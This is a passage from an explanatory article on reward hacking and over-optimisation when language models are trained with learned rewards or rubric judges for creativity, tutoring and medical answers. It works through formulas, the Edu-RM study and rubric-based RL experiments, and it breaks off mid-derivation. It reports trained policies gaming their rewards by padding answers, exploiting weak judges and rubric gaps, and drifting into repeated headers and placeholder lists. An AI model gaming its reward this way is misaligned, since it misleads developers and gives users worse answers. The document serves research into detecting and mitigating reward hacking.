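# Reward hacking and over-optimisation when a language model is trained on a learned reward for creativity and other soft qualities

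## Training a language model on a learned score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule. People compare responses, and a second model learns from their choices to score any response. Developers then train the language model to raise that score. They have used the method to make chatbots helpful and polite, and researchers have applied it to short stories, counselling and teaching. However, the score only estimates the quality. If training continues for long enough, the score can keep rising while the stories or lessons get no better, or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

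Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. Their labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

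The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The new situation is the old text with the token added. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A policy is therefore a probability distribution over all the responses the model could give to a prompt. A normal reinforcement learning problem includes a reward, such as winning a game of Go, but completing a sentence doesn't reveal how good the sentence is, so the reward has to come from somewhere else.

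### From comparisons to a score

One example prompt in the InstructGPT work asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Suppose a model produces two such stories, one sweet and conventional, the other odder. A labeller reads both and picks one. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to provide than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people prefer. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

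The *reward model* learns from these choices. It usually starts life as a language model itself. Developers remove the last layer, which predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response taken together. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, connects such numbers to human choices. If the reward model gives story A the score $r_A$ and story B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

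$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring output's chance rises to about 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

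Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the labellers' choices as closely as possible. For each pair, training minimises a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the story the labeller chose. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen story scored 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower. The push on the score gap is nearly three times as strong in the second case.

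The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, as Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A score of 12 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from two different reward models can't be compared without further work. The difference in scores also doesn't reflect how strongly each reader felt. If 73 readers in 100 choose the sweet story, the fitted gap is about 1, whether the other 27 were nearly indifferent or found it unbearable.

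A respectable reward model still departs from the human choice on roughly a quarter of pairs, partly through error and partly because people differ. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of new labellers with 70%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reported about 78% for a reward model of counselling replies that learned from clinical psychologists' annotations.

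### From a score to an update

Once the reward model is in place, the labellers are no longer needed. The policy receives the bear prompt and generates several stories, which differ because each token is drawn at random from the policy's probabilities. Each story generated for scoring during training is called a *rollout*. The reward model scores every rollout, and a training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy.

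Many current pipelines use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a variant of it. The algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, proximal policy optimisation, needs an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does away with it and takes the average score of the group as the expectation. The *advantage* of response $i$ is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

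$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here is the calculation for four invented bear stories, whose mean score is 1.3 and whose standard deviation is 0.78:

| Story | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | +1.1 | +1.40 |
| B | 1.6 | +0.3 | +0.38 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.51 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.28 |

The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, in proportion to their advantages. *COPO* (2025) describes this rule as encouraging outputs that scored above the group's average and discouraging those that scored below it. A limit on how much any one update can change a probability keeps the steps small. The slightly altered policy then writes new stories for the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

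The score arrives once, at the end of the story, and every token receives the same advantage. If story A received its 2.4 because of a fine ending, the update also makes its clumsy opening more likely. The advantage is relative to the group, so when all four stories are poor, the least poor still gets a positive advantage. When all four receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, which is why *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) treats variety within the group as necessary for learning.

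Less obviously, dividing by the standard deviation lets tiny differences in score produce as large an update as big ones. Suppose the four scores had been 1.324, 1.316, 1.309 and 1.303. The gaps would be a hundredth of what they were, and by the Bradley-Terry formula a reader would prefer the top story to the bottom one 50.5% of the time, which is barely more than chance. But the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, so the advantages would be exactly those in the table. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division and use the plain difference from the mean.

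One experiment on creative writing ran for 200 training steps. Each step used 32 story prompts and generated 16 responses to each, for a total of 102,400 stories. *DeepSeekMath*, which trained on mathematics questions, generated 64 responses to each question.

### How far the policy has moved

Researchers need a way to state how much all these updates have changed the policy. They keep a copy of the model as it stood before reward training, the *reference policy*, and measure the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the current policy from it:

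$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference policy. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

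Suppose the reference policy opens half its bear stories in the forest and half on the beach, while the trained policy opens 90% in the forest and 10% on the beach. The divergence from that choice alone is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy never opened on the beach, the divergence would be 0.69 nats. Divergence adds up across the tokens of a story, so 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

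KL divergence measures change of any kind in a policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, which increases KL divergence without improving or harming anything, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. It is still the usual measure of how strongly a policy has been optimised, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) expresses optimisation effort as a budget of KL divergence. Many training recipes also subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

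There is a way of optimising against a reward model that involves no training of the policy at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, one draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that the weights of the model stay as they were; the procedure only selects, and he notes that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra computation on an answer. Selection still changes the distribution of the responses that come out, so it too has a KL divergence from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues compute it as

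$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), drawing on later theoretical work, gives as an upper bound. The best of 4 responses sits about 0.6 nats from the reference policy, the best of 16 about 1.8, the best of 1,000 about 5.9. Gao and colleagues went as far as 60,000 responses, and that bought only 10 nats. The growth is slow because every response that best-of-n returns is one the reference policy itself produced. Reinforcement learning has no such tie. Each update starts from the policy that the last one left behind, and after enough of them the policy can produce text that the reference policy would practically never have written.

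### Soft qualities and the score as a stand-in

If a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can compare its answer with 5,050. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. A program can also check that the bear story contains a bear, a seal and a beach, but a very dull story would pass. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. The question of which poem is better has no answer key, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. Creativity, style and good teaching are *soft qualities*, meaning that people can judge them but no program can verify them. A single task can involve both soft qualities and things a program can verify. For example, a program that confirms the answer 5,050 doesn't check whether the explanation would help a twelve-year-old.

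When a program can check the answer, developers now mostly use that check as the reward. Baldo and colleagues describe such verifiable rewards as the current standard, since they hold up under much longer training than learned rewards do. But many requests have no answer that a program can check. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models and found that about 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, while about 18% were classification or question answering.

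For the open-ended majority, the alternatives to a learned reward are unattractive. Training on good examples requires someone who can write them, and part of the original case for learning from comparisons was that people can often recognise behaviour they could not demonstrate. Having people score every rollout would take too long. At five minutes a story, reading the 102,400 stories from the run described above would take more than 8,500 hours. A stronger alternative is the *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a *judge* (a language model prompted to rate responses) applies to each response. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, whereas a model fitted to preferences can pick up qualities that readers respond to but could not list. They have a stake in this, since their own method needs a preference model, but the objection is fair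 because someone who could list everything that makes a story good would have little need for comparisons.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the *true quality* $r^{\star}(x,y)$, which is what the developers actually want from response $y$ to prompt $x$, from the *proxy reward* $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, which training uses in its place. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks responses differently from the true quality. If careful readers would rank the odd bear story above the sweet one but the reward model ranks them the other way round, training pushes the policy towards the sweet one even though the algorithm is working as designed.

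Nobody can observe true quality directly, so every experiment needs an estimate of it that is kept out of the training. Some researchers ask experts. Baldo and colleagues use two external benchmarks, one for counselling and one for creative writing. Gao and colleagues use a large, fixed reward model, the *gold reward model*, as the measure of true quality and train smaller proxies on its choices.

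A reward model's 78% accuracy applies to pairs of the kind that people compared, so it doesn't mean that the model will mislead the policy on roughly a fifth of its stories. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT involved responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Training then moves the policy away from those responses and towards whatever scores highest. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a drift into regions that were thinly represented in the reward model's training data, where superficial marks of quality come to dominate the score. The initial accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the reward model judges the stories the policy produces 200 steps later, when the proxy reward may still be rising even as true quality falls.

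## A reward model for creativity in education

In *EduAlign*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) at East China Normal University trained tutoring models on a reward that scores creativity directly. They started from the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, and trained them to answer questions from pupils and teachers. The reward model, Edu-RM, gives each answer separate scores from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, personalisation (how well the answer fits the learner) and creativity. Education experts then rated the trained models' answers for the same three qualities, so the reward can be compared with human judgement.

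### How Edu-RM learned to score

Song and colleagues divided school work into 330 scenarios, each a combination of a subject, a range of school years and a type of task. They drew the first list of criteria for each scenario from interviews with experts. In each round, GPT-5 wrote questions and answers for the scenario, scored every answer from 0 to 5 on each criterion and gave a short reason. It then rewrote the prompt that generated the examples, based on the weaknesses it had found, and used the spread of scores to sharpen the wording of the criteria. If a new batch scored higher than the best earlier one, the researchers kept it and continued, for up to five rounds. Otherwise they went back to the best batch and stopped.

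The loop produced 12,390 question-answer pairs. The team added 15,000 weak answers to the same questions, generated by two small models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, to give Edu-RM examples of poor work. Edu-RM is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to predict the scores of all these examples. Unlike the reward models in the previous section, it learned from scores rather than comparisons, and it outputs three whole numbers.

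GPT-5 therefore wrote answers, scored them and revised the marking scheme. A batch could score higher because the answers had improved or because the revised criteria suited GPT-5's way of writing. The team tracked the scores of two fixed examples per scenario, which would show if the marking scheme had become more lenient. It is harder to guard against the effects of the training mix. More than half of the training set came from very small models and the rest from GPT-5, so any differences in their prose, including length and layout, help to predict the score. Edu-RM may have learned some of these differences along with the criteria.

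The study did not use human markers because in its first version, from July 2025, a reward model trained on human annotations performed worse than one trained on annotations from language models. The team suspected that the human annotators had applied the standards inconsistently.

### A full score without an original idea

Edu-RM's instructions include the same general rubric for every answer it scores. For a creativity score of 5, the rubric lists "multiple approaches, original insights, stimulating questions, and structured steps", with examples or criteria for judging the result. A direct answer that does little to encourage exploration gets a 1.

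Suppose a teacher asks how to make fractions more interesting for a class of ten-year-olds, and the policy produces this answer:

> There are three ways to bring fractions to life. For a visual approach, the teacher cuts a paper pizza into eight slices and shades some of them. For a hands-on approach, pupils halve the quantities in a recipe. For a playful approach, the class holds a team quiz. The teacher asks, "Where do we meet fractions in everyday life? What would happen if we cut the pizza into more slices?" In step 1, the teacher introduces the pizza. In step 2, groups work on the recipe. In step 3, the class holds the quiz and discusses the answers. The lesson has worked if every pupil can explain why two quarters make a half.

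The answer contains three approaches, two open questions, three steps, concrete examples and a test of success, but no original idea, since most people would think of pizzas, recipes and quizzes first. Another answer might only suggest halving the length of a guitar string so that the class can hear the note rise by an octave. That is a less usual way to introduce fractions, but because it is one idea, stated directly, it fits the description of a 1 fairly well.

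Someone applying the rubric carefully would not give the pizza lesson full marks. The description of a 3 mentions "largely conventional guidance", and a 0 is for superficial or formulaic content. But originality is harder to recognise than approaches, questions and steps, because it depends on what other people would have written. If Edu-RM learned to recognise the features that usually accompany a good idea better than the idea itself, the policy can get most of the reward by including those features.

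In one published example, a pupil asks how classmates could discuss a celebrity who was attacked online over charitable donations. The 32B base model suggests group discussion, posters and a short play about the celebrity. The trained model proposes a ten-minute role-play with four named parts, ten minutes of reflection, a branching story map and a neutral sentence for a mediator to use when talk stalls. This plan is detailed enough that a teacher could use it the next morning. But the base model had already suggested acting out the dispute, and the trained model mostly improved on its answer by developing that idea more fully.

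### From three scores to one update

A simple way to train on three scores is to average them and apply GRPO. Song and colleagues object that an average gives a quality that is already near its ceiling the same weight as one that lags far behind. Their method, Ideal-point Policy Optimization, measures how far a group of answers falls short of a perfect 5 on every quality. If $\mu_k$ is the group's mean score on quality $k$, the shortfall is

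$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_k}{5}\right)^2$$

An answer's credit is how much this shortfall would grow if the answer were removed from the group. Suppose a group of eight answers has a mean of 3 for creativity and 4.5 for helpfulness. An answer that scores 5 for creativity earns a credit of 0.049 on that quality, while one that scores 5 for helpfulness earns 0.003. Part of the difference arises because a 5 is 2 points above the mean for creativity and only half a point above it for helpfulness, but creativity also earns four times as much credit per point above the mean.

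The experts gave the 7B base model 4.58 for helpfulness, 3.60 for personalisation and 3.12 for creativity. A rule that favours the quality furthest behind will therefore tend to put the most pressure on creativity, where scoring errors are also hardest to notice.

A second rule, conflict weighting, cuts an answer's credit by up to half if the answer is above the group's mean on some qualities and below it on others. The method then standardises the credits within the group, as GRPO does with scores. The KL penalty is very light, with a coefficient of 0.001. Training lasted 40 rounds of 128 prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The total of 40,960 answers is less than half the number in the creative-writing run described earlier.

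### What the experts found

The experts preferred the trained model. Song and colleagues collected questions in interviews with school pupils and selected 200. Five researchers and doctoral students in educational AI rated the answers, two to each question, without knowing which model had written them. The 7B model's creativity rating rose from 3.12 before training to 4.09 after. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the same answers with the same rubric, also rated the trained model highest on all three qualities at both sizes.

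Experts gave the model trained with ordinary GRPO, under the same rollout and optimisation settings, 3.95 for creativity, so most of the gain did not depend on the new credit rule. Only 28 of the 200 questions called for open-ended inquiry or creation, while 56 were about subject knowledge and problem solving. The creativity rating therefore largely reflects how much exploration the model adds to ordinary answers, which is narrower than creative work.

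Edu-RM's creativity scores also agreed well with those of experts, with a correlation of 0.89 on 500 expert-labelled pairs. The questions were absent from its training data, but the pairs came from the same synthesised pool. Training a policy requires finer distinctions, because Edu-RM must rank eight answers that the policy wrote to one question. A scorer can agree closely with experts across a pool of mixed quality and still rank eight similar answers in the wrong order.

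Over the 40 rounds, the 7B policy's average creativity reward rose from about 2.75 to about 4.55, a gain of 1.80. The experts' rating rose by 0.97. The difference of 0.83 can't be treated as a measure of reward hacking, because the two gains describe different answers and come from different raters. The reward curve covers answers to the synthesised prompts used in training, and the expert ratings cover answers to the 200 questions from pupils. A point from Edu-RM also may not equal a point from an expert. Even when the experts and Claude rated the same answers with the same rubric, the GRPO model's gain in personalisation was 0.67 in the experts' ratings and only 0.39 in Claude's. A proper comparison would have Edu-RM score the same answers that the experts rated, at several stages of training.

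The curve does show that the reward was nearing its maximum. Edu-RM gives whole-number scores up to 5, so its average can reach 4.55 only if at least 55% of the answers get full marks for creativity. Because those answers all get the same score, the reward could not train the policy to prefer the more creative ones.

### The tasks that got worse

The trained models also mostly did better on public benchmarks. The clearest exceptions are in ELMES, a set of teaching tasks on which another language model, Qwen3.5, graded the answers. The table gives scores for the base model, a model trained to imitate 5,000 of the best synthesised answers (supervised fine-tuning), a model trained with PPO (the older algorithm behind InstructGPT), and the full method.

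| ELMES measure | Size | Base | Supervised | PPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-point explanation, overall | 7B | 3.10 | 3.33 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| | 32B | 3.63 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.93 |
| Role-appropriateness of the explanation | 7B | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| | 32B | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Feasibility of lesson plans in class | 7B | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| | 32B | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

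PPO's fall from 3.10 to 2.50 on knowledge-point explanation looks like over-optimisation, but it can't be attributed to Edu-RM because Song and colleagues do not state which reward PPO used or how long it trained. Their figure of 40 rounds covers their own method, its ablations, GRPO and a GRPO variant that normalises each score separately, but not PPO.

The full method raised the overall score for explanations but lowered their score for appropriateness to the role the model was meant to play. Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reinforcement learning, lowered the role score even more at 32B, from 4.3 to 2.3, so some of the decline may come from the style of the synthesised answers.

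The fall in feasibility is closer to what one would fear from a creativity reward. The 7B model's lesson plans improved from 3.1 to 4.4 on connections between core concepts and from 3.3 to 4.6 on authentic contexts, but became harder to carry out under real teaching conditions. The creativity rubric gives credit for using several approaches and carefully structured activities without setting a limit, and these take up lesson time. The evidence is thin, however. Every criterion score is a multiple of 0.1, which is consistent with averaging over only ten questions, so a half-point drop could come from a handful of lesson plans.

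The expert ratings compare only finished models, so they do not show whether quality was still rising after 40 rounds of training or had already peaked. Song and colleagues also did not measure whether the trained model helps pupils learn more, which is the aim of tutoring rewards based on student success.

A second educational reward did more visible harm. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a scorer of educational quality, distilled from pairwise judgements, which its developers also used as a reward to train a model with 4 billion parameters. Trained on this reward alone, the model beat the base model on pedagogical quality in 77.7% of comparisons but on following instructions in only 40.5%. The developers consider this consistent with over-optimisation, though they did not establish the cause. Adding a second reward for length, formatting and adherence to the instruction raised the win rates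 to 81.1% for pedagogical quality and 68.2% for following instructions. Training on that second reward alone also won 68.2% of comparisons on pedagogical quality, so much of what a judge takes for good teaching can evidently come from the form of the answer.

### Whether written criteria protect a reward

Edu-RM scores creativity with a single number. A stricter design gives each prompt its own rubric, and at every training step a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. People can read and correct such a reward, and one might expect it to be harder for a policy to exploit than a general impression of quality.

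The judge's habits still enter the score, though. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under rubric $\mathcal{R}$ as

$$J(x, y, \mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the judge's combined bias, for instance towards long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Training raises the sum, whether the increase comes from true quality or from $B$.

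Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. At the data company Scale AI, they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each field had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

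Under the weak judge, the policy increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common error, about a third of all cases, was crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

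Scores on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, confirmed that quality suffered with the weak judge. The policy trained with that judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

A strong judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it cannot penalise a fault that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy from the strong-judge run with its base model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without them.

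In ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The policy's average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The rubrics probably explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer about pregnancy should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against errors or unwanted content that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As answers met more presence criteria, they contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion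 of claims that were incorrect was practically unrelated to the criteria met. The policy therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

Another result suggests that a higher rubric score may reflect little improvement in ability. When Mahmoud and colleagues placed the rubric in the prompt, the untrained medical model scored 0.75, compared with 0.25 without it. No checkpoint of the weak-judge medical run scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubric. The untrained model could already write about most of the rubric's items once it was given the list.

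The preference for the base model deserves some caution. The "rubric-free" judges did not see the prompt's own criteria, but they did receive general instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These priorities are sensible in medicine, but they favour the base model's style. The researchers checked the panel against human experts only on the marking of individual criteria, so doctors may not share its overall preferences. The link between presence criteria and worse answers is also a correlation, since nobody retrained the policy with a more balanced rubric.

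Still, Edu-RM's creativity rubric has the same bias, since it describes a 5 as a list of things to include. The experts rated helpfulness, personalisation and creativity, with no separate score for brevity, so their ratings could have missed the kind of loss seen in the medical policy. There is some evidence against such a loss. On idea provision, an EduBench task, Song and colleagues' 7B model improved from 7.27 to 8.49 out of 10 for clarity and simplicity, and from 8.13 to 8.99 for basic factual accuracy. But the judge that gave these scores was also applying written criteria.

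Written criteria can also miss differences in creativity that teachers notice. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that design lessons. In their comments, expert teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness. When a language-model judge applied two standard rubrics, the largest gap between systems was less than 7% of the scale, and every system scored near the maximum on several criteria. A policy trained on those rubrics would have earned little extra reward for becoming more creative.

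### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Rubric Dropout*. They argue that a fixed rubric makes shortcuts too dependable. If a tidy bullet-point summary always satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized", every update reinforces the bullet points. Their method removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

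The effect is easiest to see with two invented answers, both 4 points ahead of their group. One owes its lead to a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other to four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first answer keeps either its whole lead or none of it, with equal probability, while the second loses everything only once in 16 draws. In general, if $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $\delta_{k,i}$ the amount by which answer $i$ exceeds the group's average on it, and $f$ the probability of dropping it, the variance of the lead is

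$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

An answer that relies on one heavily weighted criterion therefore produces a noisier signal than one that is better all round, and noise slows learning. Yang and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the method and do not claim to have proved that it explains the results.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The science policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. By then its answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

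Dropout made the decline smaller. With half the criteria removed, the science policy fell by 16.4 points and averaged 57.4% over steps 400 to 600, compared with 50.4% without dropout. Dropout raised the medical average from 28.2% to 30.1%. Removing 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered everything that mattered. Many rubrics also state the same requirement more than once, so removing one criterion can leave a shortcut in place. Dropping similar criteria together added another 1.5 points in science and 0.8 in medicine.

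The smaller gains may be due to chance, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was a medical policy with 4 billion parameters, which had two runs with half the criteria removed. One averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so the first gained 3 points and the second gained nothing. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between those two runs.

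Stopping early would have worked better than dropout in these experiments. The science policy without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. It is hard to know when to stop, however, because the stronger judge costs 20 times as much to run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They generate answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measure the probability the policy assigns to the same answers without it. That probability rises as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

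Dropout removes criteria at random, so it cannot supply missing ones, such as a penalty for rambling that nobody wrote down. The stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used also scored against a rubric, so their results cannot show whether a reader without one would prefer the trained policy.

Other researchers have tried to improve the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before training begins, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found and proposes protocol-level rubrics. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into separate dimensions of quality and found that some dimensions systematically got worse as the total score rose. They compare answers within each dimension separately, so that a dimension with many criteria cannot crowd out the others. To find dimensions that the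 rubric omits, they look for qualities that are reflected in judgements of the whole answer but not named by any criterion. This brings back the kind of overall preference signal that written criteria were supposed to replace. In chat, science and medicine, their method generally gave better answers than training on a single reward.

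## Over-optimisation and how it is measured

In several of the rubric runs, the policy's answers improved for a while and then got worse, although the training judge's score kept rising. This later stage, when the proxy reward rises while true quality falls, is called *over-optimisation*. *Reward hacking* is a broader term for any behaviour that raises a policy's reward without the improvement its developers wanted. A policy that pads its answers because the judge gives longer answers higher scores is hacking the reward, even if the padding does no harm.

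Over-optimisation and reward hacking require different evidence. Over-optimisation concerns how the learned reward and true quality each change during training, so researchers have to measure true quality several times. Comparing only the base and finished models can miss it. For example, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge finished well above its base model on HealthBench, even though it had declined from its peak. To establish reward hacking, someone usually has to read the answers and work out what earned the score.

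### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is possible for a policy to improve by the proxy and get worse in truth. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's responses and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ their average proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$\tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

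A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would look like progress and be a step backwards.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is incomplete but safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

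The robot either cleans a room or leaves it, so it has only eight policies. A language model has infinitely many, because it can shift probability between responses by any amount. Skalse and colleagues proved that with this freedom, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does, or if it gives them all the same value and so provides nothing to learn from.

Three invented bear stories show why the condition is so strict:

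| Story | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 0 |
| Sweet | 2 | 1 |
| Odd | 3 | 3 |

The reward model ranks all three correctly. A policy that always writes the sweet story has a true quality of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that writes the odd story half the time and the dull one half the time averages 1.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers quality. This could be ruled out only if the gaps between scores were proportional to the gaps in quality. Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee that, because the fitted gaps reflect how many readers preferred a story, not how much better they found it.

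Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable, so the definition is a poor way to tell good reward models from bad ones. In the bear example, a policy that kept maximising the proxy would eventually always write the odd story, which is also the best one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking. The definition also counts cases that training is unlikely to reach, such as an excellent policy with a very low proxy reward.

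*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold instead. It considers only proxies that correlate with true quality on the reference policy's behaviour, and asks whether the policy that maximises such a proxy, $\pi^{*}_{\tilde{r}}$, is worse than the reference policy. In the formal version that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives, the proxy is hackable if

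$$J(\pi^{*}_{\tilde{r}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is closer to what developers care about, which is whether they would have done better not to train at all. It is also a stricter condition than over-optimisation, because quality can fall far below its peak and still be above its starting level, as it did in the medical run with the weak judge.

### Noise and tampering

Random errors in a reward model do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that the proxy reward $\hat{X}$ is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that quality and noise both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The expected true quality of a response with proxy reward $\hat{x}$ is then

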